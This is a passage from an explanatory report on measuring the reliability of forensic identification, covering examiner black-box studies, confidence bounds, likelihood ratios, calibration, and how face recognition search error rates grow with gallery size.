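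That example is hypothetical, but Khan and Carriquiry found evidence in the data of two studies that examiners who made more than their share of errors also left more questions unanswered. When this happens, the published error rate is too low. Many answers can be missing. In a palm print study described in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, 102 of the 328 enrolled examiners never answered a question.

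The samples can also be too easy. Several early firearms studies used closed sets, in which every bullet or cartridge case had a matching gun somewhere in the test. An examiner could then pick the closest match each time or work by elimination. PCAST pooled four such studies and found two false positives among more than 10,000 answers, a rate of about 1 in 5,100. In the Ames study, where the matching gun was often absent, the rate calculated the same way was 1 in 66. A face search test in which every probe image shows someone in the gallery has the same defect, so it cannot measure the false positive identification rate.

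Monson and colleagues argue that their material was harder than most casework, so their error rates may be an upper limit on those in real cases. But the examiners knew they were taking part in a study and may have behaved differently than they do at work. In a commentary, Morrison (2025) cites an experiment with blind tests in which firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" substantially more often when they realised that a sample was a test. If examiners are more cautious in tests than at work, a test could understate the number of false identifications even when its samples are hard.

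An average error rate is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the examiner who worked on a particular case. In the FBI study, 80% of the examiners made no errors with bullets, while one wrongly identified four of 18 non-matching bullets. Morrison therefore argues that a court needs data on how the examiner in question performs under conditions like those of the case. Software is easier to test this way, because a tester can run the same version of an algorithm on every available sample. But the people who review the software's candidate lists vary in accuracy as much as other examiners do.

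### The inconclusive answers of an AI system

Software has its own versions of "no value" and "inconclusive". The detector may fail to find a face, or a quality check may reject the picture before any comparison. Some systems also abstain when a score falls between two cut-offs. All of these outcomes remove difficult cases, so the error rate depends on how the tester counts those cases.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 searches, each with an image of someone who is in the gallery. The software rejects 300 of the images and fails to return the right person for 35 of the remaining 700. The false negative identification rate is 5% if the tester leaves out the rejected images and 33.5% if they count as misses. A developer would look at the 5% to see how well the matching algorithm works, but an investigator who wants to know how often a search will find the offender needs the 33.5%.

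Rejected images have the opposite effect on the false positive identification rate. If the tester also runs 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, and the software rejects 300 images and returns someone for 21 of the other 700, the rate is 3% excluding the rejected images and 2.1% including them. The lower rate counts the rejected images as correct results, although the software never searched the gallery for them.

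Testers can avoid the dispute by reporting how many images the system refused, separately for people in the gallery and people not in it. Users also need to know whether they can override a refusal. If a test excluded blurred images and an investigator forces the system to search with one, the published error rate does not cover that search. In a police search without a threshold, software that has accepted an image always returns candidates, so only the human reviewer can answer "inconclusive".

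### How far off could the measured rate be?

Even a perfectly designed test has a limited number of trials, so luck affects the result. An examiner with a true error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 comparisons. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

For a count of errors, the standard exact method is named after Clopper and Pearson. Suppose that a test has *n* independent trials and *k* errors. The upper 95% bound is the error rate *p* at which a result this good, with *k* errors or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. It is the solution of

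Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials go wrong.

With no errors, only the first term remains:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if a test produces no errors in 100 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With only 25 trials, as PCAST notes, it could be as high as 1 in 9.

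The same rule determines how large a test must be. To support a claim that a system errs less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials, and if two occur, about 6,300. A vendor who reports perfect results on 200 samples has shown only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%.

PCAST thought juries should hear the upper bound because the main danger was that they would underestimate the false positive rate. For the FBI fingerprint study, it excluded inconclusive answers and counted six errors in 3,628 comparisons, or 0.17%, with an upper bound of 0.33%, or 1 in 306. The upper bound was 1 in 18 for the Miami-Dade study and 1 in 46 for the Ames study. A judge later planned to give the Ames bound to a jury. A jury that hears only the bound might mistake it for the most likely rate, so it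 seems better to report both the observed rate and the bound.

PCAST also said the bound means there is a 5% chance that the true rate is higher, which is a common mistake. The 5% is the chance of getting a test result this good if the true rate were at the bound, not the probability that the true rate is above it. A more important limitation is that the calculation accounts only for random variation. The bound of 1 in 306 makes no allowance for volunteers, missing answers or unrealistic samples, and a larger test with the same faults would give a narrower interval around the wrong number.

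### Why a million comparisons are not a million trials

The exact method assumes that trials are independent, so an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. That was not true of the Ames study, where five examiners made nearly all the false identifications. Baldwin and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which gives each examiner a separate error rate and estimates how widely those rates vary. Their two-sided 95% interval for the false positive rate was 0.36% to 2.26%. The exact method would have given an interval about half as wide, roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. PCAST noticed how much the examiners differed but still used the exact method, so its bound of 1 in 46 is probably too optimistic.

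Samples, like examiners, may not be independent of one another. All the latent prints in the 2011 fingerprint study came from 21 people, and two of the six false positives involved the same latent print. Four of the five latent prints that led to false positives came from galvanised metal, where ridges often showed up light instead of dark. The newer study had 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs, but its 150 latent prints came from only 23 people (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

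The problem is far greater in tests of software, because a computer can easily compare everyone with everyone else. A test with one photograph each of 2,000 people has 1,999,000 possible pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 1,999 of them. If the software makes no false match, applying the 3/*n* rule to all the pairs gives a misleadingly low limit of 1.5 in a million on the false match rate. Using each person only once would give 1,000 pairs, which are independent if the people were chosen at random, and the limit would be 3 in 1,000.

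The right answer lies somewhere between these figures, which differ by a factor of 2,000, and depends on whether errors cluster around certain people. An algorithm may easily confuse some faces with many others, and a test that includes none of those faces cannot measure how often they cause errors. If a test of 2,000 randomly chosen people includes no such face, up to 0.15% of the population could still have one. Adding ten more photographs of each person would multiply the number of comparisons by more than 100 without changing that limit.

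A NIST iris recognition test has the same structure. It compared 5,078 images of 691 twins with one another, producing 25.7 million scores. The 691 people form only about 238,000 pairs, so there were roughly 100 scores for each pair of people. NIST collected the scores to study how similar twins' eyes are. An error rate calculated from them would be much less precise than one from 25 million independent trials.

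Live scanning outside the laboratory has the same problem. If the faces that police scanned in Croydon were independent trials, one false alert in almost half a million faces would give an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 on the false alert rate. But some people presumably walked past the cameras many times, and every face was compared with the same watchlist. If a different watchlist included someone who looks like a regular commuter, that commuter could trigger a false alert every day.

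To allow for dependence, testers can estimate uncertainty by resampling whole people instead of single comparisons. They draw people at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculate the error rate, and repeat this many times to see how much the rate varies. A test report should at least state the number of people as well as the number of comparisons.

### An interval beside each rate

NIST publishes a report card for each iris recognition algorithm it tests, and the layout would suit other identification systems. One card, updated in May 2026, covers searches that used both eyes against a gallery of 500,000 people. With the threshold set for a false positive identification rate of 1%, the false negative identification rate was 0.51%. Beside that rate, the card lists a margin of ±0.07 percentage points at a 90% confidence level. At a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, the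 false negative rate was 0.61%, with the same margin.

The upper end of a two-sided 90% interval is also a one-sided 95% upper bound, so these figures give PCAST's kind of bound directly. For the 1% setting, it is 0.58%. The card lists the dataset and the failure-to-enrol rate, which is the share of images from which the software could not make a template. That rate was zero for this algorithm, so the software did not lower its error rate by rejecting difficult images. NIST also warns that some apparent trends across gallery sizes may be random, and it omits results for racial groups with too few people in the data.

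The card gives no margin for the false positive identification rate because the testers chose the threshold that produced exactly 1% or 0.1% on their own data. An agency that uses the same threshold on other people will get a somewhat different rate. Uncertainty in this rate matters most for decisions to arrest or detain someone, so testers preparing a card for such uses should set the threshold in advance, test it on new people, and report an interval for false positives too.

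## What should a system report instead of "match"?

An error rate describes how a system performs over many comparisons, but an official deciding whether to make an arrest often has only one comparison to go on. The word "match" conveys little about that comparison. If the threshold is 0.6, similarity scores of 0.61 and 0.95 both count as matches and 0.59 does not, although 0.95 is probably much stronger evidence than 0.61. Most forensic statisticians would replace "match" with a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another.

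### Combining the ratio with other evidence

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that two images show the same person, H₂ the hypothesis that they show different people, and E the result of the comparison. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H₁ in the light of E:

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) / P(E)

The same rule holds for H₂. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

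P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The last bracket is the prior odds, the odds that the images show the same person before anyone considers the comparison. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the two gives the posterior odds.

The examiner or the software should supply the ratio, and the detective, judge or juror should supply the prior odds from everything else in the case, such as an alibi or a witness. If the examiner let the alibi influence the ratio, the jury would count it twice.

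Suppose that any of 10,001 people could have committed a crime and nothing yet points to the suspect, so the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. A face comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The posterior odds are 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the offender was certain to produce a result like this one, about ten of the 10,000 innocent people would produce one too, so the suspect is one of about eleven such people, only one of whom is the offender.

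A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means a 99.9% probability that the suspect is the offender only if the odds were even before the comparison. Many people would read it as 99.9% whatever the earlier odds were, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

| Prior odds | Probability of the same person after a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 to 100 | 90.9% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 9.1% |
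| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Morrison (2022) points out in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* that an examiner who reports an "identification" is in effect claiming a probability of 1. No finite likelihood ratio can produce that probability unless the decision-maker was already certain. Morrison lists the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the forensic regulator for England and Wales among the bodies that favour likelihood ratios. DNA laboratories adopted them widely in the 1990s, but one survey found that only 13% of laboratories used them for glass, and in many other fields almost nobody did.

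### Turning a similarity score into a ratio

Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026), in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, describe the usual way of calculating a likelihood ratio from a similarity score:

1. Collect pairs of images that are known to show the same person, and pairs that are known to show different people. Both should resemble the images in the case.
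2. Run the software on every pair to obtain two sets of scores.
3. Fit a curve to each set, showing how often each score occurs.
4. Find the height of both curves at the score from the case, and divide the same-person height by the different-person height.

For example, suppose same-person scores for sharp images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and different-person scores follow one with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12. At a score of 0.5, the heights of the curves are 2.13 and 0.0129, a ratio of about 166.

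Now suppose that the probe image is blurred. In tests on equally blurred images, the same-person mean falls to 0.35 and the different-person mean rises to 0.15, while the spreads stay the same. These figures are invented, but they show how much the choice of test images matters:

| Score in the case | Ratio from tests on sharp images | Ratio from tests on blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
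| 0.5 | 166 | 34 |

An examiner who used the sharp-image curves for the blurred picture would take the first result as evidence of different people, when it slightly favours the same person. The examiner would also overstate the second result about fivefold.

Real scores can be harder to model than this. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation method* (Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly, 2016) describes scores from fingerprint software that saves time by abandoning unpromising comparisons early. The scores fell into three separate groups, one containing only the value −1, so a single smooth curve could not describe them. The researchers modelled each group separately and combined the results.

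For faces, the main difficulty in converting a software score into evidential value is finding suitable images. *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), a review of forensic uses of facial images, warns that the conversion needs a substantial amount of data that match the case in image quality and demographic group. Staff at the Netherlands Forensic Institute use face recognition software alongside their own examination. The institute's *Computer assists NFI experts in comparing faces in photographs* (2022) says that converting the score is more complicated than obtaining it, especially when the photographs are poor.

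One answer is to measure how easily the software confuses a probe image with images of other people. *From facial images of different quality to score based LR* proposes a "confusion score", which an examiner obtains by comparing the probe image with low-quality pictures of strangers. The examiner can then choose a method of converting similarity scores to likelihood ratios that suits the image's quality. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation in automated forensic facial image comparison* tested three kinds of conversion and found that those that accounted for image quality or facial features did better than one that treated all images alike.

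### Checking whether the ratios are right

A tester can check the accuracy of a system's ratios only as a group, by running the system on many new pairs of images of known origin, because nobody can look up the correct ratio for a single pair. If the system is well calibrated, a ratio of 20 should be 20 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs.

A Tippett plot has two curves. For each likelihood ratio, one curve shows the share of same-person pairs that received at least that ratio, and the other shows the share of different-person pairs that did. Readers can see from the plot how often the system strongly supported the wrong conclusion.

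There is also a limit on how often that should happen. Among different-person pairs, the average of correctly calculated ratios cannot exceed 1, because

Σ P(E | H₂) × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] = Σ P(E | H₁) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over every result that different people can produce. Since ratios are never negative, at most 1 in 1,000 different-person pairs can have a ratio of 1,000 or more, or the average would be too high. The same holds for any other number. If a vendor's system gives ratios above 1,000 to 2% of different-person pairs, its ratios are too large.

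To sum up performance in one number, testers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. The idea is to start each trial with even odds, update them with the system's ratio, and penalise the system according to how little probability it gave to the truth. With even prior odds, a ratio LR gives the same-person hypothesis a probability of LR / (1 + LR). If the two samples do come from the same person, the penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, which equals log₂(1 + 1/LR). For samples from different people it is log₂(1 + LR). Cllr gives both kinds of pair equal weight:

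Cllr = ½ [mean over same-source pairs of log₂(1 + 1/LR) + mean over different-source pairs of log₂(1 + LR)]

A perfect system scores 0. A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no information and scores exactly 1, because log₂ 2 = 1. Misleading ratios can push the score above 1, in which case users would do better to ignore the system.

Suppose a system reports a likelihood ratio of one million whenever it favours the same person and one in a million whenever it does not. In a test with 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs, it gets ten different-person pairs wrong and all the others right. It is correct in 190 of 200 trials, but its Cllr is 0.997, barely better than the 1 that an uninformative system would score, because each of the ten mistakes carries a penalty of almost 20 before averaging.

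The system's main fault is in the numbers it attaches to its answers. In this test it favoured "same person" for all 100 same-person pairs and 10 of the 100 different-person pairs, so a ratio of 10 would have been right for those answers. With that ratio, and a ratio of 0 for the others, Cllr falls to 0.24. This lowest achievable value, called Cllr-min, measures how well the system separates the two groups. The remaining 0.76 comes from poor calibration. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) warns that neither part is enough on its own to judge the ratios.

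Ramos and colleagues show how a laboratory can use these measures to accept or reject a method. They required their new method to have a Cllr no higher than an older method's 0.16 on simulated marks from 26 people. It scored 0.14 and passed. On marks from real cases it scored 0.165, slightly above the limit, but the limit applied only to the simulated marks.

The real marks also had weaknesses as test material. There were 58 of them, which the researchers divided into 481 overlapping groups of five ridge details for some tests, so the groups were far from independent. Nobody knew for certain who had left the marks, so the researchers relied on examiners' identifications, which excluded any marks the examiners could not identify.

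A Cllr of 0.165 doesn't mean the same thing in every field, because easier samples give a lower Cllr. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (2024) calls for shared benchmark data so that systems can be compared on the same material. For use in a particular case, it is more important that the test samples resemble that case, as *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) says of tests on disputed texts.

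### Similar faces and unusual faces

Suppose two men in separate cases each have a photograph that scores 0.5 against the probe image. The first probe image shows a very ordinary face, and the second shows a face that resembles hardly anyone else's. The second score should count as stronger evidence, because a stranger would rarely look that similar to the second face by chance. But the method described so far uses only the score, so it gives both a ratio of 166.

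Statisticians call this a score-based ratio. A feature-based ratio uses the measurements themselves:

LR = P(features in the probe image | the suspect's features, H₁) / P(features in the probe image | H₂)

The numerator of a likelihood ratio reflects how similar the two images are, and the denominator reflects how typical the features are in the population. Morrison and Enzinger (2018) argued in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* that a score measuring only similarity cannot give a meaningful ratio for a case. Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024) are more tolerant of such scores in *Common or specific source, features or scores*. They proved that adding information, and updating the probabilities correctly, can lower the expected loss of the best decision but never raise it. On that view, a ratio that ignores typicality can still improve decisions,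 though it is less useful than it could be.

Feature-based ratios are hard to calculate because they require modeling many measurements at once. In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, Vergeer (2026) used a neural network to calculate them for 1,053 pieces of glass from casework, each described by the amounts of 18 chemical elements. The usual statistical model assumes that these amounts follow bell curves, both within a pane of glass and between panes. When they do not, the standard way of fitting the model gives badly calibrated ratios. Vergeer instead trained the model directly to lower Cllr, and repeated the experiment with 21 random splits of the data.

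The best version had an average Cllr of 0.034. The best earlier feature-based method had scored 0.15 on similar glass from German cases. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's existing system still did better, at 0.022. That system starts with a feature-based ratio and then corrects it against test results, after which the answer no longer splits neatly into similarity and typicality. The institute's system is currently the better choice for making good decisions, though a feature-based ratio would be easier to explain to a court.

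In Vergeer's results, a typical run had a Cllr of only 0.0225, but its largest likelihood ratios were too large. When the prior odds were 1 to 1,000 or lower, it performed worse than a system that always reports a ratio of 1. Cllr can hide this fault because it assumes even prior odds. Testers should also measure performance at the low prior odds that are common when police start with many possible suspects.

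Vergeer's data came from glass. A face template is a much longer list of numbers whose meaning is less obvious, but researchers have found ways to include typicality for faces too. *Embedding Aggregation for Forensic Facial Comparison* (2023) describes a method that combines the templates from several images of the unknown person before calculating a ratio. In the best case, this reduced Cllr for CCTV images from 0.249 to 0.012. *Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation*, a later version of the work, explains that the combined template goes into a statistical model that accounts for how typical the face is. Most published face systems are still score-based, including one that Minaglia and colleagues developed in 2025 for images of different quality.

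### How large a ratio can the data support?

With the curves for sharp images, a score of 0.8 gives a ratio of about eight million. Suppose the different-person curve came from 1,000 independent pairs, none of which scored above 0.6. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.3% of different-person pairs could still score above 0.6. Even if every same-person pair scored above 0.6, the test would directly support a ratio of only about 330 for scores in that range.

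The other factor of more than 20,000 comes from assuming that the bell curve holds far beyond the highest score anyone observed. That assumption might fail if, for instance, the population includes a few close relatives or lookalikes. To support a ratio of one million from test results alone, a laboratory would need about three million independent pairs of different people. A laboratory with fewer pairs can cap its ratios at the largest value its data support, and report "at least 300" instead of eight million.

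DNA laboratories can justify much larger ratios because they use the theory of genetic inheritance to combine the frequencies of separate parts of a profile, rather than counting matches between whole profiles. Morrison warns that most other fields have no such theory and must rely on data.

Even DNA analysts have trouble when that theory is less useful. Men inherit most of the Y chromosome from their fathers almost unchanged, so analysts cannot treat its parts as independent. If a Y-chromosome profile from a crime scene has never appeared in the reference database, analysts still have to estimate how common it is. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods for the Rare Type Match Problem* (2026) compared methods that different countries use for this. Some use counts of whole profiles, and others use the frequencies of their parts.

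### Do examiners' words overstate the evidence?

Face examiners rarely have a number to report, so they use phrases such as "strong support for the same person". Some guidelines attach a range of ratios to each phrase. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) used results from a black-box study and several proficiency tests to check whether such phrases were justified.

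For each pair of faces, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the examiners' answers on the scale. They added up the curves separately for same-person and different-person pairs, then divided one total by the other to get a ratio at each point on the scale. Each pair was given the ratio at its average answer.

The black-box study used pairs of photographs selected by NIST researchers. The highest ratio for any pair was about 27, and more than half of the examiners chose "strong support" for that pair. The highest ratio was about 50 in tests by the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), and 264 and 506 in tests by two American providers.

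The published answers to ENFSI's 2022 test allow a simpler check. Sixty examiners each judged ten same-person and ten different-person pairs, which gives 600 answers of each kind. Dividing the number of times examiners used a phrase for same-person pairs by the number of times they used it for different-person pairs gives that phrase's ratio in the test.

| Answer | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | Ratio |
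|---|---|---|---|
| Weak support for same person | 93 | 41 | 2.3 |
| Support for same person | 95 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Strong support | 108 | 29 | 3.7 |
| Very strong support | 76 | 4 | 19 |
| Extremely strong support | 63 | 1 | 63 |

The phrases are in the right order, but they are much too strong. In ENFSI's test, "very strong support" meant a ratio between 100 and 10,000. Forensic providers in Britain and Ireland use a scale on which even "strong support" means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000. The ratio of 63 in the last row depends on a single wrong answer, so the true value could be much lower or higher.

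Aggadi and colleagues conclude that examiners overstate the evidence by several orders of magnitude. The size of the gap depends on the scale. They compare the top result in the NIST study with a range of 10,000 to 1,000,000, but the examiners in that study used a scale without numbers. Many of the test pairs were also deliberately difficult. ENFSI's 2022 test concentrated on photographs taken at different ages, and clearer pictures might justify stronger words. Still, in the ENFSI tests, a median of 75% of examiners chose a phrase stronger than the calculated ratio, even though they had the scale's numbers.

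Morrison objected to an earlier study of firearms examiners that used the same method, because a ratio based on many examiners' answers may not fit the examiner who worked on a particular case. Aggadi and colleagues reply that they set out to check the scales, not to calculate ratios for court. For casework, Morrison suggests starting with the pooled results and adjusting them as an examiner completes blind tests, so that the ratio gradually reflects that examiner's performance.

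Palm print examiners are similar in this respect. *Quantifying the strength of palmprint comparisons* (2025) applied the method to palm prints and found surprisingly low ratios for some comparisons that most examiners had called identifications. Aggadi and colleagues suspect that the scales' large numbers came from DNA work. The British regulator's guidance is more cautious and describes ratios above 1,000 as unlikely when data are limited.

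### Two programs and one DNA sample

A calculated ratio depends on choices, as a phrase does, though it can look more objective. In the Oral Hillary case, STRmix gave a ratio of 300,000 in favour of a match, while TrueAllele found no statistical support for one. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the STRmix result would raise the probability that Hillary's DNA was in the sample to about 97%. If "no support" means a ratio of about 1, the TrueAllele result would leave it at about 0.01%.

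Programs can give results this different because a DNA mixture does not show how many people contributed to it or how much DNA each person left. Some genetic markers from a small contribution may go undetected, and some signals may be noise. Each program models these effects differently, and the laboratory chooses some of the settings.

Only tests on similar mixtures of known origin could show which program was better calibrated. Hillary's acquittal does not settle the question, because the verdict concerned guilt and the STRmix result was not in evidence. A well-calibrated program should give a ratio of 300,000 or more to at most 1 in 300,000 people whose DNA is not in the mixture. Checking that directly would take about 900,000 trials without an error. A laboratory could simulate that many DNA profiles on a computer, but to test face recognition it would need photographs of real people.

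A court that had seen only one of the two results would not have known how much the result depended on the choice of program. Before an irreversible decision, it seems reasonable to run a second validated system and disclose both results. But multiplying the two ratios would be a mistake, because both come from the same sample.

### Compared with whom?

Under H₂, the picture shows someone else, but H₂ does not specify who that might be. Morrison and Enzinger explain that a ratio is the answer to a specific question, and that the defence's explanation determines which population is relevant.

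Suppose the defendant in the sharp-image example says that his brother committed the crime. The different-person scores should then come from pairs of brothers. If their mean is 0.40 instead of 0.10, with the same spread, a score of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.9 instead of 166. The score is strong evidence that the thief is the defendant rather than a random stranger, but it gives no reason to think the thief is the defendant rather than his brother. A similar problem arises when police find a suspect through a database search, because the software selected that person for looking like the probe image.

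There may be no single correct comparison population. If witnesses agree that the thief was a young white man, pairs of young white men are a better comparison than pairs of adults in general. If they disagree, an examiner can calculate the ratio for several groups and report all the results. The group should fit what is known about the offender, because choosing it to fit the suspect would assume part of what the comparison is supposed to test.

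### The legal and philosophical objections

In the English murder case *R v T* (2010), a shoe print examiner estimated how common the pattern, size and wear of the defendant's shoe were, and multiplied the figures to get a ratio of about 100. The jury heard only that there was "moderate" support for the view that the shoe had made the print. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that data on shoes were too uncertain for this kind of mathematical formula, though it accepted such calculations for DNA.

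Many forensic statisticians protested, and a 2011 position statement defending likelihood ratios had 31 authors and supporters. They argued that poor data are a reason to be cautious about the number but do not change the logic. An examiner who says "moderate support" without calculating it must still assume something about how common the shoes are. The court was right that the defence could not challenge figures it had not seen, but banning the formula would make that problem worse because the examiner's assumptions would no longer be written down.

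Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, two statisticians at NIST, raised a deeper objection in 2017. Bayes' rule describes how a person should update their own beliefs, so a juror who applies it has to use their own likelihood ratio. An expert's ratio reflects the expert's choice of data and model. If a juror multiplies that ratio by their own prior odds, the result combines two people's beliefs, and Bayes' rule does not show that it is right for either of them. Lund and Iyer wanted experts to show how much the ratio changes under a range of reasonable assumptions.

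Defenders replied that jurors routinely rely on expert opinions they could not have formed themselves, and can reject the expert's ratio if cross-examination exposes a weakness. Calibration is a better answer. If a system's ratios have proved accurate on thousands of relevant comparisons, a juror has reason to adopt them even without sharing the expert's beliefs. Vergeer similarly argues that how a system arrives at its number does not matter for decision-making, as long as the system is well calibrated on relevant data.

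Lund and Iyer's objection still applies to the choice of relevant data. Morrison accepts that this choice is subjective, but notes that the examiner can make it before analysing the items in the case, without knowing which side it will help. This guards against bias but does not remove the uncertainty, so even people who reject the rest of Lund and Iyer's argument have good reason to report a range of ratios, as they request.

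### Will police and jurors understand it?

Experiments suggest that many people misread likelihood ratios, especially when examiners put them into words. Kristy Martire and colleagues found in 2013 that mock jurors told that evidence gave "weak" support to the prosecution often took it as favouring the defendant. In a 2012 Dutch study, Jan de Keijser and Henk Elffers found that judges and defence lawyers also often misunderstood such statements and overestimated how well they understood them.

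The ratio is also of little use to a detective without prior odds, which police have no routine way of estimating. Software could help by showing the probability that follows from several different prior odds, as in the table for a ratio of 1,000. The detective would then see that the same result could mean a probability of 91% with a hundred other possible suspects and 0.1% with a million. A police force could test whether officers understand such a display before relying on it. "Match" is easier to understand, but most people take it to mean that the software has found the right person.

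## What happens to the error rate when one person is searched for among millions?

A one-to-one comparison gives a system one chance to mistake a stranger for the person in the probe image. A search gives it one chance for every person in the gallery. Let *f* be the false match rate and *N* the number of people in the gallery, none of whom is the person in the probe image. Each comparison correctly rejects a stranger with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* are correct with probability (1 − *f*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false match is

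1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but its effect depends on the gallery:

| People in the gallery | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a million people produces one false match on average, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because some searches produce several and others none. Systems designed for one-to-one checks do much worse. The European Union allows a false match rate of 0.05% for faces in its border system. At that rate, a search of only 10,000 strangers would produce at least one false match more than 99% of the time.

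### Where real searches depart from the formula

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the error rate per comparison from the errors in a search test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports 331,201 searches for people who were not in a gallery of 12 million, which amounts to almost four trillion comparisons. If one search in 400 returns a match, there are 828 false positives, or about one for every five billion comparisons.

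The NIST researchers warn that this figure is meaningful only if the software makes 12 million separate comparisons, which some algorithms don't. NIST lets developers organise the gallery in advance to speed up searching, and some algorithms adjust their scores for a larger gallery so that the operator does not have to raise the threshold. Nobody can work out from a one-to-one test how such a system will perform on 12 million people, so someone has to run the searches.

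Independence is also doubtful, because some faces resemble many others. Suppose that one person in 100 has a face that the software confuses with one stranger in 10,000, and that it never makes a mistake with anyone else. The average false match rate is still one in a million. In a gallery of a million people, the formula predicts a false match in 63% of searches. The true figure is 1%, but those searches all involve the same people, who get about 100 false matches each time. These numbers are invented and extreme, but they show that the formula can overstate the average risk while understating the risk for a few people who are almost certain to be falsely matched.

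Grother and colleagues found that resemblances between people limit how far an operator can reduce false positives. Strict thresholds remove most strangers but leave lookalikes, siblings and twins. At the strictest settings, some of the remaining "false positives" are correct matches, counted as errors because the gallery wrongly lists the same person under two names.

### What NIST's search results measure

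NIST reports two error rates for face searches. The first is how often the right person is not ranked first when there is no threshold. The second is the false negative identification rate at a fixed false positive identification rate. The table compares the best algorithms in the 2021 report with those in an earlier report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018). Both tests searched police photographs of 12 million people.

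| Error | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person is not ranked first, with no threshold | 0.45% | about 0.1% |
| The right person is missed, when only 1 in 1,000 searches for absent people may return anyone | 10.7% | 3% to 5% |

Part of the improvement came from NIST removing images that should never have been in the test, including tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts. Even so, the 2021 miss rate was at least 30 times higher with the strict threshold than with no threshold. Only two algorithms had miss rates of 3% to 5%, and every other algorithm the researchers plotted missed more than 8%.

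Gallery size matters much less when there is no threshold. A larger gallery contains more people who might outrank the right one, but Grother and colleagues found that misses generally rose slowly as galleries grew to 12 million. Misses rise faster when the operator must also limit false positives. In 2018 an algorithm called Yitu-2 missed 1.6% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million, and 12.4% in one of 12 million. The false positive identification rate was 0.1% in both tests, but the photographs probably differed, so gallery size may not explain the whole increase.

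Algorithms have improved since 2021, so these miss rates should not be taken as current. *NIST Validation*, by the Japanese developer NEC, cites a 2022 NIST result with a miss rate of 0.17% at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%. This may not be comparable with the 3% to 5%, because a smaller gallery would make a low miss rate easier to achieve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another developer, says it came first in NIST's search of 12 million police photographs and cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% in a year. Neither claim gives an error rate, and an agency buying a system should ask for the rates themselves.

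Clean fingerprints are easier to search for than faces. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that Idemia's software missed 0.03% of people in a new NIST test that searched 1.6 million images of left and right index fingers, at a false positive identification rate of 0.1% or lower. The prints came from known people, not from crime scenes.

None of these results is a predictive value. NIST could not provide one for police searches because that would require knowing how often police galleries contain the person being sought.

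### When the wanted person is not in the gallery

The share of searches in which the person is actually in the gallery varies greatly between uses. Nearly everyone who boards a cruise ship through a face recognition gate is a booked passenger whose face is in the gallery. When a licensing office checks whether applicants already hold a driving licence under another name, hardly any of them should be in the gallery. In a criminal investigation, there is generally no guarantee that the person is or isn't in it, as Grother and colleagues noted in 2018.

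Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches on a system with a false negative identification rate of 10% and a false positive identification rate of 5%, and that officers accept whatever the software returns. If 400 of the wanted people are in the gallery, the system finds 360 of them. It also returns a stranger in 5% of the other 600 searches, or 30. Of the 390 identifications, 30 are wrong, or about 8%. If only 50 of the wanted people are in the gallery, about half of the identifications are wrong, although the software and its error rates are the same.

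| Wanted people in the gallery | Correct identifications | False identifications | Share that are false |
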